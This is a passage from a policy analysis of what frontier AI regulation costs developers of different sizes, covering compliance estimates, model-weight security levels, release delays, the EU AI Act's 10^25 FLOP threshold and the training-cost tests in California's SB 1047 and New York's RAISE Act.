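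- For technical documentation and a quality management system (the company's written procedures for checking its own compliance), it used a flat €360,000.

On the other side of the comparison is the investment in the model, meaning chips, other hardware, energy and a year of salaries. Adding up the three items gives these totals:

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance share |
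|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold, so the cost appears mostly fixed. As a share of investment, the developer of the smallest model pays about nineteen times as much as the developer of the largest, though still little more than 1%.

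Belfield (2024), a supporter of compute thresholds, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers with more resources are probably better able to handle regulation, so compliance would be a small fraction of development cost above a compute threshold. That seems right but incomplete, because a developer can invest heavily or have large sales and still have a very thin profit margin.

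The Future Society's percentages are also somewhat too low, because it charged the full price of the chips to a single model, while companies use their chips for many. If each model were charged a fifth of the hardware cost, the compliance share would be about 1.8% at 10^24 FLOP and 0.3% at 10^26. Falling chip prices also raise the share over time, because a model of a given size needs less investment each year but the evaluators' salaries don't fall with it.

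Counting the full €360,000 for every model also hides an advantage of large developers. Most of that sum pays for the quality management system, and a company needs only one. If the system costs €330,000 and the documents for each model cost €30,000, a developer with five models at 10^25 FLOP pays about €0.72 million per model, compared with €0.98 million for a developer with one.

The Future Society's calculation leaves out the cost of the appropriate level of cybersecurity that Article 28b required. It also leaves out delay, fines, lawsuits and the computing used in tests. Because it priced a draft, its figures are not estimates of what the duties in the final Act cost.

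The Future Society also took a side in the debate, using the results to argue for stricter binding rules than the negotiators were then considering. It says that it chose cautious assumptions, and its use of San Francisco salaries, which it puts at two to three times European ones, is cautious. Its estimate for outside evaluation no longer looks cautious. It put a single one-month evaluation at about €92,000, including the developer's staff time, while the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' range costs three times that and the most expensive at the same level about six times. Correcting the estimate changes the conclusion very little, because even with a $1 million audit, compliance at 10^26 would cost only about 0.1% of the investment.

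### The 17% and €400,000 figures

Much larger percentages appear in the debate over the EU Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites an estimate from a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total expense, and one from a 2024 paper by Koh and colleagues that it could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system.

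Both numbers concern what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on how a system is used. Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan can qualify even if it is small and cheap. Another part of the Act sets separate duties for frontier models. Those duties were not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal.

A compliance cost percentage calculated for a cheap system can't be applied to an expensive one. Paperwork that costs €30,000 is 17% of the cost of a €176,000 system, but less than 0.01% of The Future Society's estimate of GPT-4's cost. Applying 17% to GPT-4 would give a compliance bill of €78 million, about 75 times what The Future Society estimates that bill would be.

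The €400,000 figure is closer to part of a frontier developer's compliance costs, partly because The Future Society took its documentation costs from the Commission's work on high-risk systems. But the figure covers different duties and does not include tests for dangerous abilities. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* quotes another estimate in its account of the Code of Practice. Germany's Federal Statistical Office expected compliance for a high-risk system to cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year after that, so the same caution applies. The Code gives no cost estimate and states only that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources."

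### Securing the model

A thief who copies a model's parameters, or weights, gets the whole model without paying to train it. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection against this. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, SL2 stops professionals looking for an easy target, and SL3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, puts most frontier laboratories between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The speaker presents this as a personal estimate, since the companies don't publish this information.

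*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft prepared with security staff from the leading laboratories. It would require developers to train models on a network with no outside connection, in buildings that follow the American government's rules for rooms holding intelligence secrets. Only heavily vetted employees could enter the secure areas without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs. The chips would need security features that manufacturers take years to develop.

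SL5 security would also slow research. Outside data would be held in isolation until software and human reviewers had screened it. Each secure store of weights would stay in one building, with so little outgoing bandwidth that training a model across several sites might become infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and stress that a company can't add it at short notice.

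The only overall cost estimate for SL5 is very rough. According to an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, full-scale SL5 facilities will require "tens of billions in funding" and should be owned by the government. That figure appears to cover whole data centres, much of which a developer would have needed anyway, so the added cost of security is smaller. The essay does not give that cost separately. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can already use proven technology to build a less ambitious kind of SL5 centre, for running finished models. However, these centres have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

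SL5 is currently a voluntary target, so its cost does not belong in an estimate for today's laws. If legislatures required it above some level of capability, the leading developers would have to pay first. They might also pay more, because they would be adding security to data centres they had already built. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that it is simpler and cheaper to include security from the start, which a newcomer that has not built anything yet could plan to do.

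A smaller developer often rents its computing, so its security is limited by its provider's. It also has less influence over chip makers, whom Thiergart and colleagues advise laboratories to approach while the chips are still being designed. Most of the cost depends on the site rather than on how much the developer earns from the model housed there.

IFP argues that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't, and IAPS expects companies to underinvest because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft. A common legal minimum for security would help with both problems, and a leading company already near that minimum would spend little to comply.

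### What a law adds to existing practice

The cost of a law is only the spending that would not have happened without it. The Future Society's calculation assumes that every affected company already has a red team, so it counts the five extra employees but not the red team itself. A developer with no red team would have to hire one as well, and would spend more than the estimate.

Anthropic says SB 53 formalises what leading companies already do, and the same seems true of at least part of the EU's Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with the published policies and model reports of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Published commitments don't prove that companies keep them, and the paper doesn't estimate what closing the gaps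 would cost. Many developers already publish a "system card" or "model card", a report on a new model's abilities and risks. SB 53's transparency report adds almost no cost for a developer whose card already contains the required information, because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, that card counts as compliance.

A company that has met one law can also reuse much of the work for the next. The sponsors of New York's bill relied on this in August 2025, when they argued in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025) that similar duties in New York had to be feasible because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the EU's Code. That agreement is decent evidence that the signatories can afford the duties. It is weaker evidence about a company that has not yet built a safety team, which would find the first law more expensive to meet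 than later ones.

An example with invented figures shows how differences in revenue and existing staff combine. Suppose a law requires the work of seven specialists at $300,000 each. A leader with $10 billion in revenue already employs five and hires two more, for $0.6 million. A follower with $500 million in revenue employs none and hires all seven, for $2.1 million. The follower's extra cost is 0.42% of revenue and the leader's is 0.006%, a seventyfold difference. If both had to hire all seven, the difference would be twentyfold. Neither company is likely to close because of these costs.

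The leader's current practice is an imperfect guide to what it would give up under a law, because it can now cut voluntary testing when money or time is short, and a law would take away that choice. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE bill, says in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that laboratories are already shortening their safety evaluations. If so, a law that held them to their earlier practice would cost them more than a comparison with today's practice suggests. Some followers would have built safety teams anyway because business customers ask for them, so their added cost is smaller than in the example.

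### The cost of waiting

Delayed release may be the largest compliance cost. Bores describes a company that spends six months on safety testing while a rival spends three. The rival launches first and takes some of the company's customers, so the company cuts its next round of testing to three months, then two, then one. Bores uses the example to argue for a legal minimum, but it also implies that developers value a few months of sales more than the tests they give up.

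Under The Future Society's assumptions, evaluating a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about eleven months on average if a developer did every step in sequence. It assumed more than five months for internal evaluations and three for external ones, with a 90% chance of having to repeat the external ones. The actual delay would be much shorter, because developers can start testing during training and run internal and external evaluations at the same time. The Future Society's cost estimate counts only salaries for those months, not any cost of the delay itself.

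Suppose a young laboratory with no other product spends $100 million a month on staff and rented chips. A two-month delay then costs it $200 million, not counting any lost customers. That is more than a hundred times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a model at 10^26. If the staff and chips can move straight on to the next model, much of that money is not wasted, but the sales still come two months later.

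A delay usually costs a leader more in dollars because it sells more, but it probably costs a follower more in proportion to its resources. A leader can keep selling its previous model while it waits, whereas a follower's new model may be competitive only for a short time before the leaders overtake it again. If a leader's model sells well for twelve months and a follower's for six, a three-month delay takes a quarter of the leader's selling time and half of the follower's. The follower may also need a successful launch to persuade investors to fund the next training run.

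Leading developers are also better protected if the rule delays only a model's release. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from a company's own use of them to automate AI research, more than from selling access. A laboratory that can use its new model internally while regulators or auditors examine it keeps much of that value, unlike a company that depends on sales.

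If every developer must wait three months, the order of launches stays the same, and the careful company in Bores's example no longer loses customers for being careful. But if only models beyond the existing frontier need the extra tests, only the leader waits, and its six-month lead shrinks to three months.

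## The European Union's 10^25 FLOP presumption

The EU's AI Act bases a developer's duties on what its model can do, and uses training compute as a rough guide to capability. The classification rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, has no test of revenue, staff or funding. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations therefore takes on the same legal duties as Google. How far the Act spares smaller firms depends on how many of them train models that large and what relief those firms get.

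### Two tiers of models

The lower tier covers general-purpose AI models. The Act gives no compute figure for this tier, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only a guide. A speech-transcription system trained with 10^24 operations does not qualify, because it does one narrow job. A small model can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

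The Commission's draft set the figure at 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that its example models below 10^23 FLOP, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

For many large language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with a simple formula:

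C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

The Act requires providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, to document each lower-tier model, give information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model is in the upper tier.

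The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. That total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private training data, even data that the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests, as well as experiments that only informed the developer's staff.

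The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A large customer base can therefore help bring a model into the upper tier, but no rule exempts a model from that tier because its developer has little revenue. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after a refusal.

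### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

The procedure above 10^25 has four steps.

1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates the total compute, including later fine-tuning. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%.
2. If the total will exceed 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. Companies plan large runs in advance, so this deadline can pass before training even begins.
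3. The developer may attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and should supply test results or forecasts of them.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives reasons. Before a rejection, the developer can see a draft of the decision and respond.

Firms well behind the leaders should find it easier to rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission, "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, so the case for a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations gets stronger each year as the leading models improve. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept planned safeguards as an argument, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

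However, a developer that contests the label must still meet its duties until the Commission tells it that it has accepted the arguments, and the guidelines set no deadline for that. A developer that notifies before training has months in which to get an answer, but it has to argue from forecasts of the model's capabilities. If it waits for test results, it may have to comply before its arguments are accepted. Even after an acceptance, the developer must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

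### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many smaller firms adapt existing models instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects few firms to reach this threshold for now.

If the original model is in the lower tier, the new provider only has to document its own changes and the data it added. If the original has systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the upper-tier duties. A provider that modifies a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could therefore enter the upper tier with a little over 4 × 10^24 operations of its own, much less than 10^25.

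The rule is stricter for a firm that cannot find out how much compute the original model took. If a start-up adapts a systemic-risk model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and knows that figure, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the original developer keeps the figure secret and the start-up can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25, which is one sixth as high. Leading developers often don't publish their training compute, which can add to the legal risk of the firms that build on their models.

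The one-third rule applies only to those other than the original developer. Orrick points out that further training by the original developer never creates a new model. The developer must still keep its documents and risk assessments up to date, but it doesn't become a new provider.

### Duties, fines and enforcement

For models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Act adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them.

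Much of the Code sets deadlines that apply regardless of a company's size. A developer must approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. It must review the framework every year and, for its most capable models, generally update its risk report every six months. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The developer must also have security that protects against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

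A company that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance by other means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that non-signatories may also get more requests for information. This gives a firm with few lawyers a good reason to sign.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, reaching 30% for a firm with €50 million in turnover. The Commission can set a lower fine and may count a company's adherence to the Code in its favour, but the maximum is not reduced for small firms.

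Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which helps only companies that had launched a model by then. In its guidelines, the Commission promises particular consideration for companies that had not yet launched a systemic-risk model, so that they can bring their first one to market on time. How much this helps them depends on the officials who apply the guidelines.

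### Relief for small and mid-sized firms

The Code does make allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", the next size up. They mainly concern paperwork and management.

- These firms may include less detail in their risk report on a model, as far as their size and capacity require.
- One board member can oversee systemic risk, where a larger company would normally have a committee.
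- The board can check the company's risk procedures itself, without an internal audit department.
- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may help them arrange outside evaluations and monitor a model after launch.

According to a recital, small firms may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but the commitments themselves only allow a shorter report. None of the allowances removes the need to evaluate a model, secure it or report incidents. They save staff time on some of the cheaper tasks, so they reduce the fixed cost of compliance only slightly.

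The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than what is already free. Strong security is expensive, so this exemption may be worth more to a firm trailing the leaders than all the size-based relief combined. The leaders' best models won't qualify, but a firm that does qualify is selling access to a model weaker than a free one, so it is poorly placed to challenge the leaders.

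### Who can skip outside evaluation

The Code requires independent evaluators to test a model as well as the developer's own staff. There are two exemptions.

One exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. Any company can use this exemption, but it may help small laboratories most if the leading ones have already booked the few good evaluators. This is a real possibility, since the Commission describes the market for outside evaluation as still developing.

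The other covers a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares its new model with an earlier one, the safe reference model, and has to show three things for the risk in question:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
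- It knows of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

An earlier model can serve as the reference only if it has gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes this when the model is the developer's own. For another company's model, the developer needs the parameters and everything else needed for a full risk assessment.

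A firm with an earlier model can therefore use the exemption much more easily than a newcomer. Suppose a leading laboratory releases a flagship model and then two cheaper versions that score no higher. It needs outside evaluators only for the flagship. A new laboratory whose first model matches one of the cheaper versions also needs outside evaluators, because it has no earlier model of its own to use as a reference and lacks access to the leader's internal information. An open-weight model might serve as the reference, but only if its developer has released far more than the parameters.

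The status also exempts the developer from giving outside researchers free access to the model after launch, updating its risk report every six months and publishing summaries. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

The advantage is probably small. A leader can't use the exemption for its next flagship if that model is materially more capable than the last, and those launches matter most in competition. A newcomer also gains a reference as soon as its first model has been through the process, so the exemption favours experience more than size. One outside evaluation at the prices in the audit estimates would not stop a serious laboratory, though a month's delay to its only product might hurt.

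A larger problem is that Samwald and colleagues designed the Code for a small number of companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warn that the 10^25 FLOP threshold may soon fail to single out the most advanced models.

### How a fixed line moves down the market

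The 10^25 threshold was about a fifth of the training compute of the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 operations. By February 2025, it was about a fiftieth of that of the largest model, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3, released that month.

The cost of training a model above the threshold has also fallen. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's comments suggest that the training cost only a few tens of millions of dollars. That is a large sum for a start-up, but many well-funded ones could pay it.

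Two forecasts estimate how many models might follow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total supply of compute. They assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates that gives the slower one three times the weight. They allot 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when most training compute went to the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it.

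Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the size of the largest training run from how much a company invests in hardware, how much computing each dollar buys and how long the run lasts. Epoch then assumes that other models are distributed below the largest one roughly as they were in the past, and samples from that distribution to count how many exceed a given threshold.

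| Forecast | Line | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The low and high figures mean different things in the two forecasts. Kumar and Manning give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true number. Epoch's figures come from separate scenarios. In its low scenario, investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. In the high scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models come that close. The middle scenario continues past trends and has a $200 billion cluster in 2030.

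If Epoch's middle count grows steadily between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 120 at the start of 2029, compared with Kumar and Manning's 81. The forecasts are fairly close given their uncertainty, but they are not independent, because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models. That database includes a model only if it is, for example, widely used, highly cited or expensive to train, and it misses more models the further a threshold falls behind the frontier. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 but considered only 156 of them notable. Both forecasts for 10^26 may therefore be a little low, and Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 probably more so.

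The count for the EU may also be lower, because some of these models will never go on sale there. Kumar and Manning point out that the law itself might discourage companies from releasing them in the EU.

### The models already above it

The most recent full count from Epoch AI's own data, which runs to mid-2025, lists 33 models with at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that are probably below that threshold but could be above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months, even though by Epoch's estimate more than thirty already had.

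Epoch's estimates are rough because it had to infer many models' compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Commission should provide a better count, because Article 52 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

The 33 models come from twelve developers, within the range the Code's chairs had in mind. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. The rest come from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

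The models closest to the threshold come from developers that are smaller or less established in AI. Six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP: two from Inflection and one each from Mistral, Huawei, Zhipu and Aramco. No OpenAI, Google or Anthropic model with a numerical estimate is below 1.6 × 10^25. So even in 2025, the exact position of the threshold mattered mostly to firms other than the leaders.

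These are counts of models, and the number of firms will grow more slowly. Twelve developers made the 33 models, an average of nearly three each. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's middle forecast of 165 models would mean 60 developers. The real number will probably be lower, because the leading developers keep adding models and the count includes old ones. But even 30 developers would be twice the 15 companies at the top of the chairs' range.

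### Whom the compute test misses

The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. Its errors affect some kinds of firm more than others.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, favours companies that already have a large model. The guidelines count the compute used to generate those outputs towards the small model's total, unless the data is public, but they don't count the compute used to train the large model. A competitor without a large model that reaches the same ability by training from scratch may exceed the threshold. The leaders' advantage may be smaller than it looks, however, because the guidelines treat everything a developer derives from one large training run as the same model, so a distilled version may share the status of the model it came from.

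More efficient training helps skilled developers of any size stay below the threshold. None of Epoch's 33 models comes from DeepSeek, although its models were already competing with the leaders'. A less efficient firm can face heavier duties for a weaker model. Training at low numerical precision has the opposite effect, because the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A company that saves money this way reaches 10^25 FLOP on a smaller budget.

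The test also excludes compute used to run the model, so a company could start with a modest model, use a lot of compute on each answer, and compete with models in the upper tier while staying out of it. The Commission could designate such a model, but it would first have to identify it and justify the designation.

The compute test is hardest on a firm that trains a conventional large model from scratch and gets ordinary results, a description that fits a typical follower better than a leader.

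### Proposals to move the line

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this without a new law, through a delegated act, which adjusts details of an existing one. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, and other experts also supported a revision, but because they wanted regulators to concentrate on the most dangerous models.

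Progress since then has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but says the Commission had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. The EU amended the Act that July, but the Commission's text of 27 July still has the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

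Epoch's list gives an idea of what a change would do. Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate.

| Line | Models at or above it | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 12 |
| A tenth of the largest run (4.6 × 10^25) | 6 | 5 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 |

The second option would have left Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI covered. The third would have left only Anthropic and xAI covered, although the eight models without an estimate all come from OpenAI and Google, and some of them may also exceed 10^26. Either change would have released all the smaller developers.

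A higher fixed threshold would soon be outdated, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in less than two years. A threshold tied to the largest run would cover a much steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with little change through 2028. However, a relative threshold would make planning harder, because a company's status would depend on how much compute its rivals use. The threshold would never fall, so a rival's larger run could only move a company out of the upper tier, but the company couldn't count on that when budgeting for its own model.

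The Future of Life Institute page records three other remedies the chairs suggested. The Commission could set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, look for thresholds based on capability, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that they recommend compute only as a first filter. Catching too many models at first is acceptable if a second step quickly releases the ones that don't belong. As written, the EU rule has both steps, since crossing the threshold creates a presumption but the final classification depends on the model's capabilities.

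A firm that contests the presumption must still comply with the duties while the Commission decides. This adds little cost for a leading developer, which would not succeed in rebutting the presumption anyway and already does most of the required work. A firm just above the threshold may have to pay for a safety framework and evaluations, as well as lawyers, even if the Commission later accepts its case.

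## Training-cost tests in California's SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act

Before California and New York adopted revenue thresholds, each state's legislature passed a bill that used training cost to spare small developers. Both bills set their main threshold at $100 million in computing costs. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York removed the cost test from the RAISE Act before the law took effect. No company ever had to comply with either test, so the evidence on how they would have worked comes from the bills' wording and the arguments over them.

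### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early version had a compute threshold but no cost test. Wiener later announced at a public meeting that the bill would cover only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

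The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered two kinds of model:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million;
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

The tests counted only the cost of computing, which the developer had to estimate from average cloud prices at the start of training, regardless of what it paid. Owning cheap chips or receiving free cloud credits therefore didn't help a developer stay below the threshold.

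Training with 10^26 operations costs $100 million if a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing is more expensive than that, every model above the compute threshold also exceeds the cost threshold, so the cost test exempts no one. If the price halves, a model needs more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. As computing gets cheaper, the amount of compute needed to reach the cost threshold rises, while the EU's compute threshold stays fixed. SB 1047 also let a state agency change the compute thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024).

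The duties were much heavier than those in today's state laws. Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against sophisticated attackers, be able to shut it down completely, and have a written safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

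If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

An earlier version of SB 1047 would also have made cloud companies and frontier developers publish uniform prices. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, published by the bill's sponsors, presented this as a way to give smaller developers equal opportunities. The final text dropped the pricing requirement but kept a plan for a public computing cluster that start-ups could use, which would go ahead only if the legislature later funded it.

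### The case for a cost test

Supporters argued that a company able to spend $100 million on computing for one model can afford to check whether the model is safe. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on LessWrong, calls it "obvious nonsense" for such a company to present itself as the little guy. The Future Society estimates that compliance for a model at 10^26 operations would cost about €1.4 million, which supports the argument because that is roughly 1.5% of $100 million. A $1 million audit would raise the share to about 2.5%. However, the estimate leaves out security and delay, both of which SB 1047 could have made expensive.

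A cost test is also practical because a developer has a budget before training and can tell in advance whether the law will apply.

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) adds that the large laboratories had already promised to do this kind of testing. The bill would therefore have added less to their costs than to a newcomer's.

Large technology companies did not welcome the bill. Transformer reports that the trade association TechNet and the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, opposed it. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that large companies would oppose the bill if the exemption works. But the bill also exposed them to lawsuits and shutdown orders, which is reason enough to oppose it.

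### Start-ups, investors and the veto

Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, organised a letter against the bill. More than 140 technology companies signed it, including some in healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Probably few of them were close to spending $100 million on a model. The National Venture Capital Association also objected, calling the bill's standards ambiguous and often impractical and warning that start-ups might leave the state (NVCA, 2024).

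The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the most detailed criticism. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI start-ups routinely had higher training costs. Several companies it had funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But a start-up can spend that money on many models, as well as on data and staff. The letter gives no example of a start-up that had used $100 million of computing on one model.

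Some of the letter's other claims were based on misreadings of the bill. It warned that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But most of the duties applied only to a "developer", and a company that modified someone else's model became one only if its fine-tuning exceeded the threshold. The letter also cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign of how many the bill would soon cover. That threshold was for fine-tuning a covered model, and the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of the compute needed to be covered.

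As a16z said, the version it criticised had no cost threshold for fine-tuning. The legislature amended the bill twice more that month, and the final text includes the $10 million test. It also requires a senior officer to sign the yearly compliance statement, but drops the penalty of perjury that a16z had objected to.

The letter also describes an indirect harm that no threshold can prevent. If a court ordered a developer to shut down a covered model, start-ups that had built products on it could suddenly lose access and then their business, even though they had no duties under the law.

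Governor Newsom vetoed the bill for nearly the opposite reason. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on how people use a system, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He did not say that the threshold would catch start-ups. Taken literally, his objection to the threshold would support covering some smaller developers. Yet the law he signed a year later, SB 53, kept the compute threshold and limited the heavier duties to companies with high revenue.

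### Whose spending counts?

Andreessen Horowitz kept arguing against cost tests after the veto. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) makes three main objections, two of which are much weaker against the actual bills than against cost tests in general.

They argue first that developers increasingly build on each other's models, so no one can say what a given model cost. In their example, Developer A spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that Developer B spent $40 million training, which leaves unclear whether the cost to count for A is $10 million or $50 million. Under SB 1047 the answer would not have mattered, since even the total is below $100 million. If B's model had cost $200 million, B would have had the main duties. A would have had them too only if its own fine-tuning, not counting B's spending, exceeded both 3 × 10^25 operations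 and $10 million.

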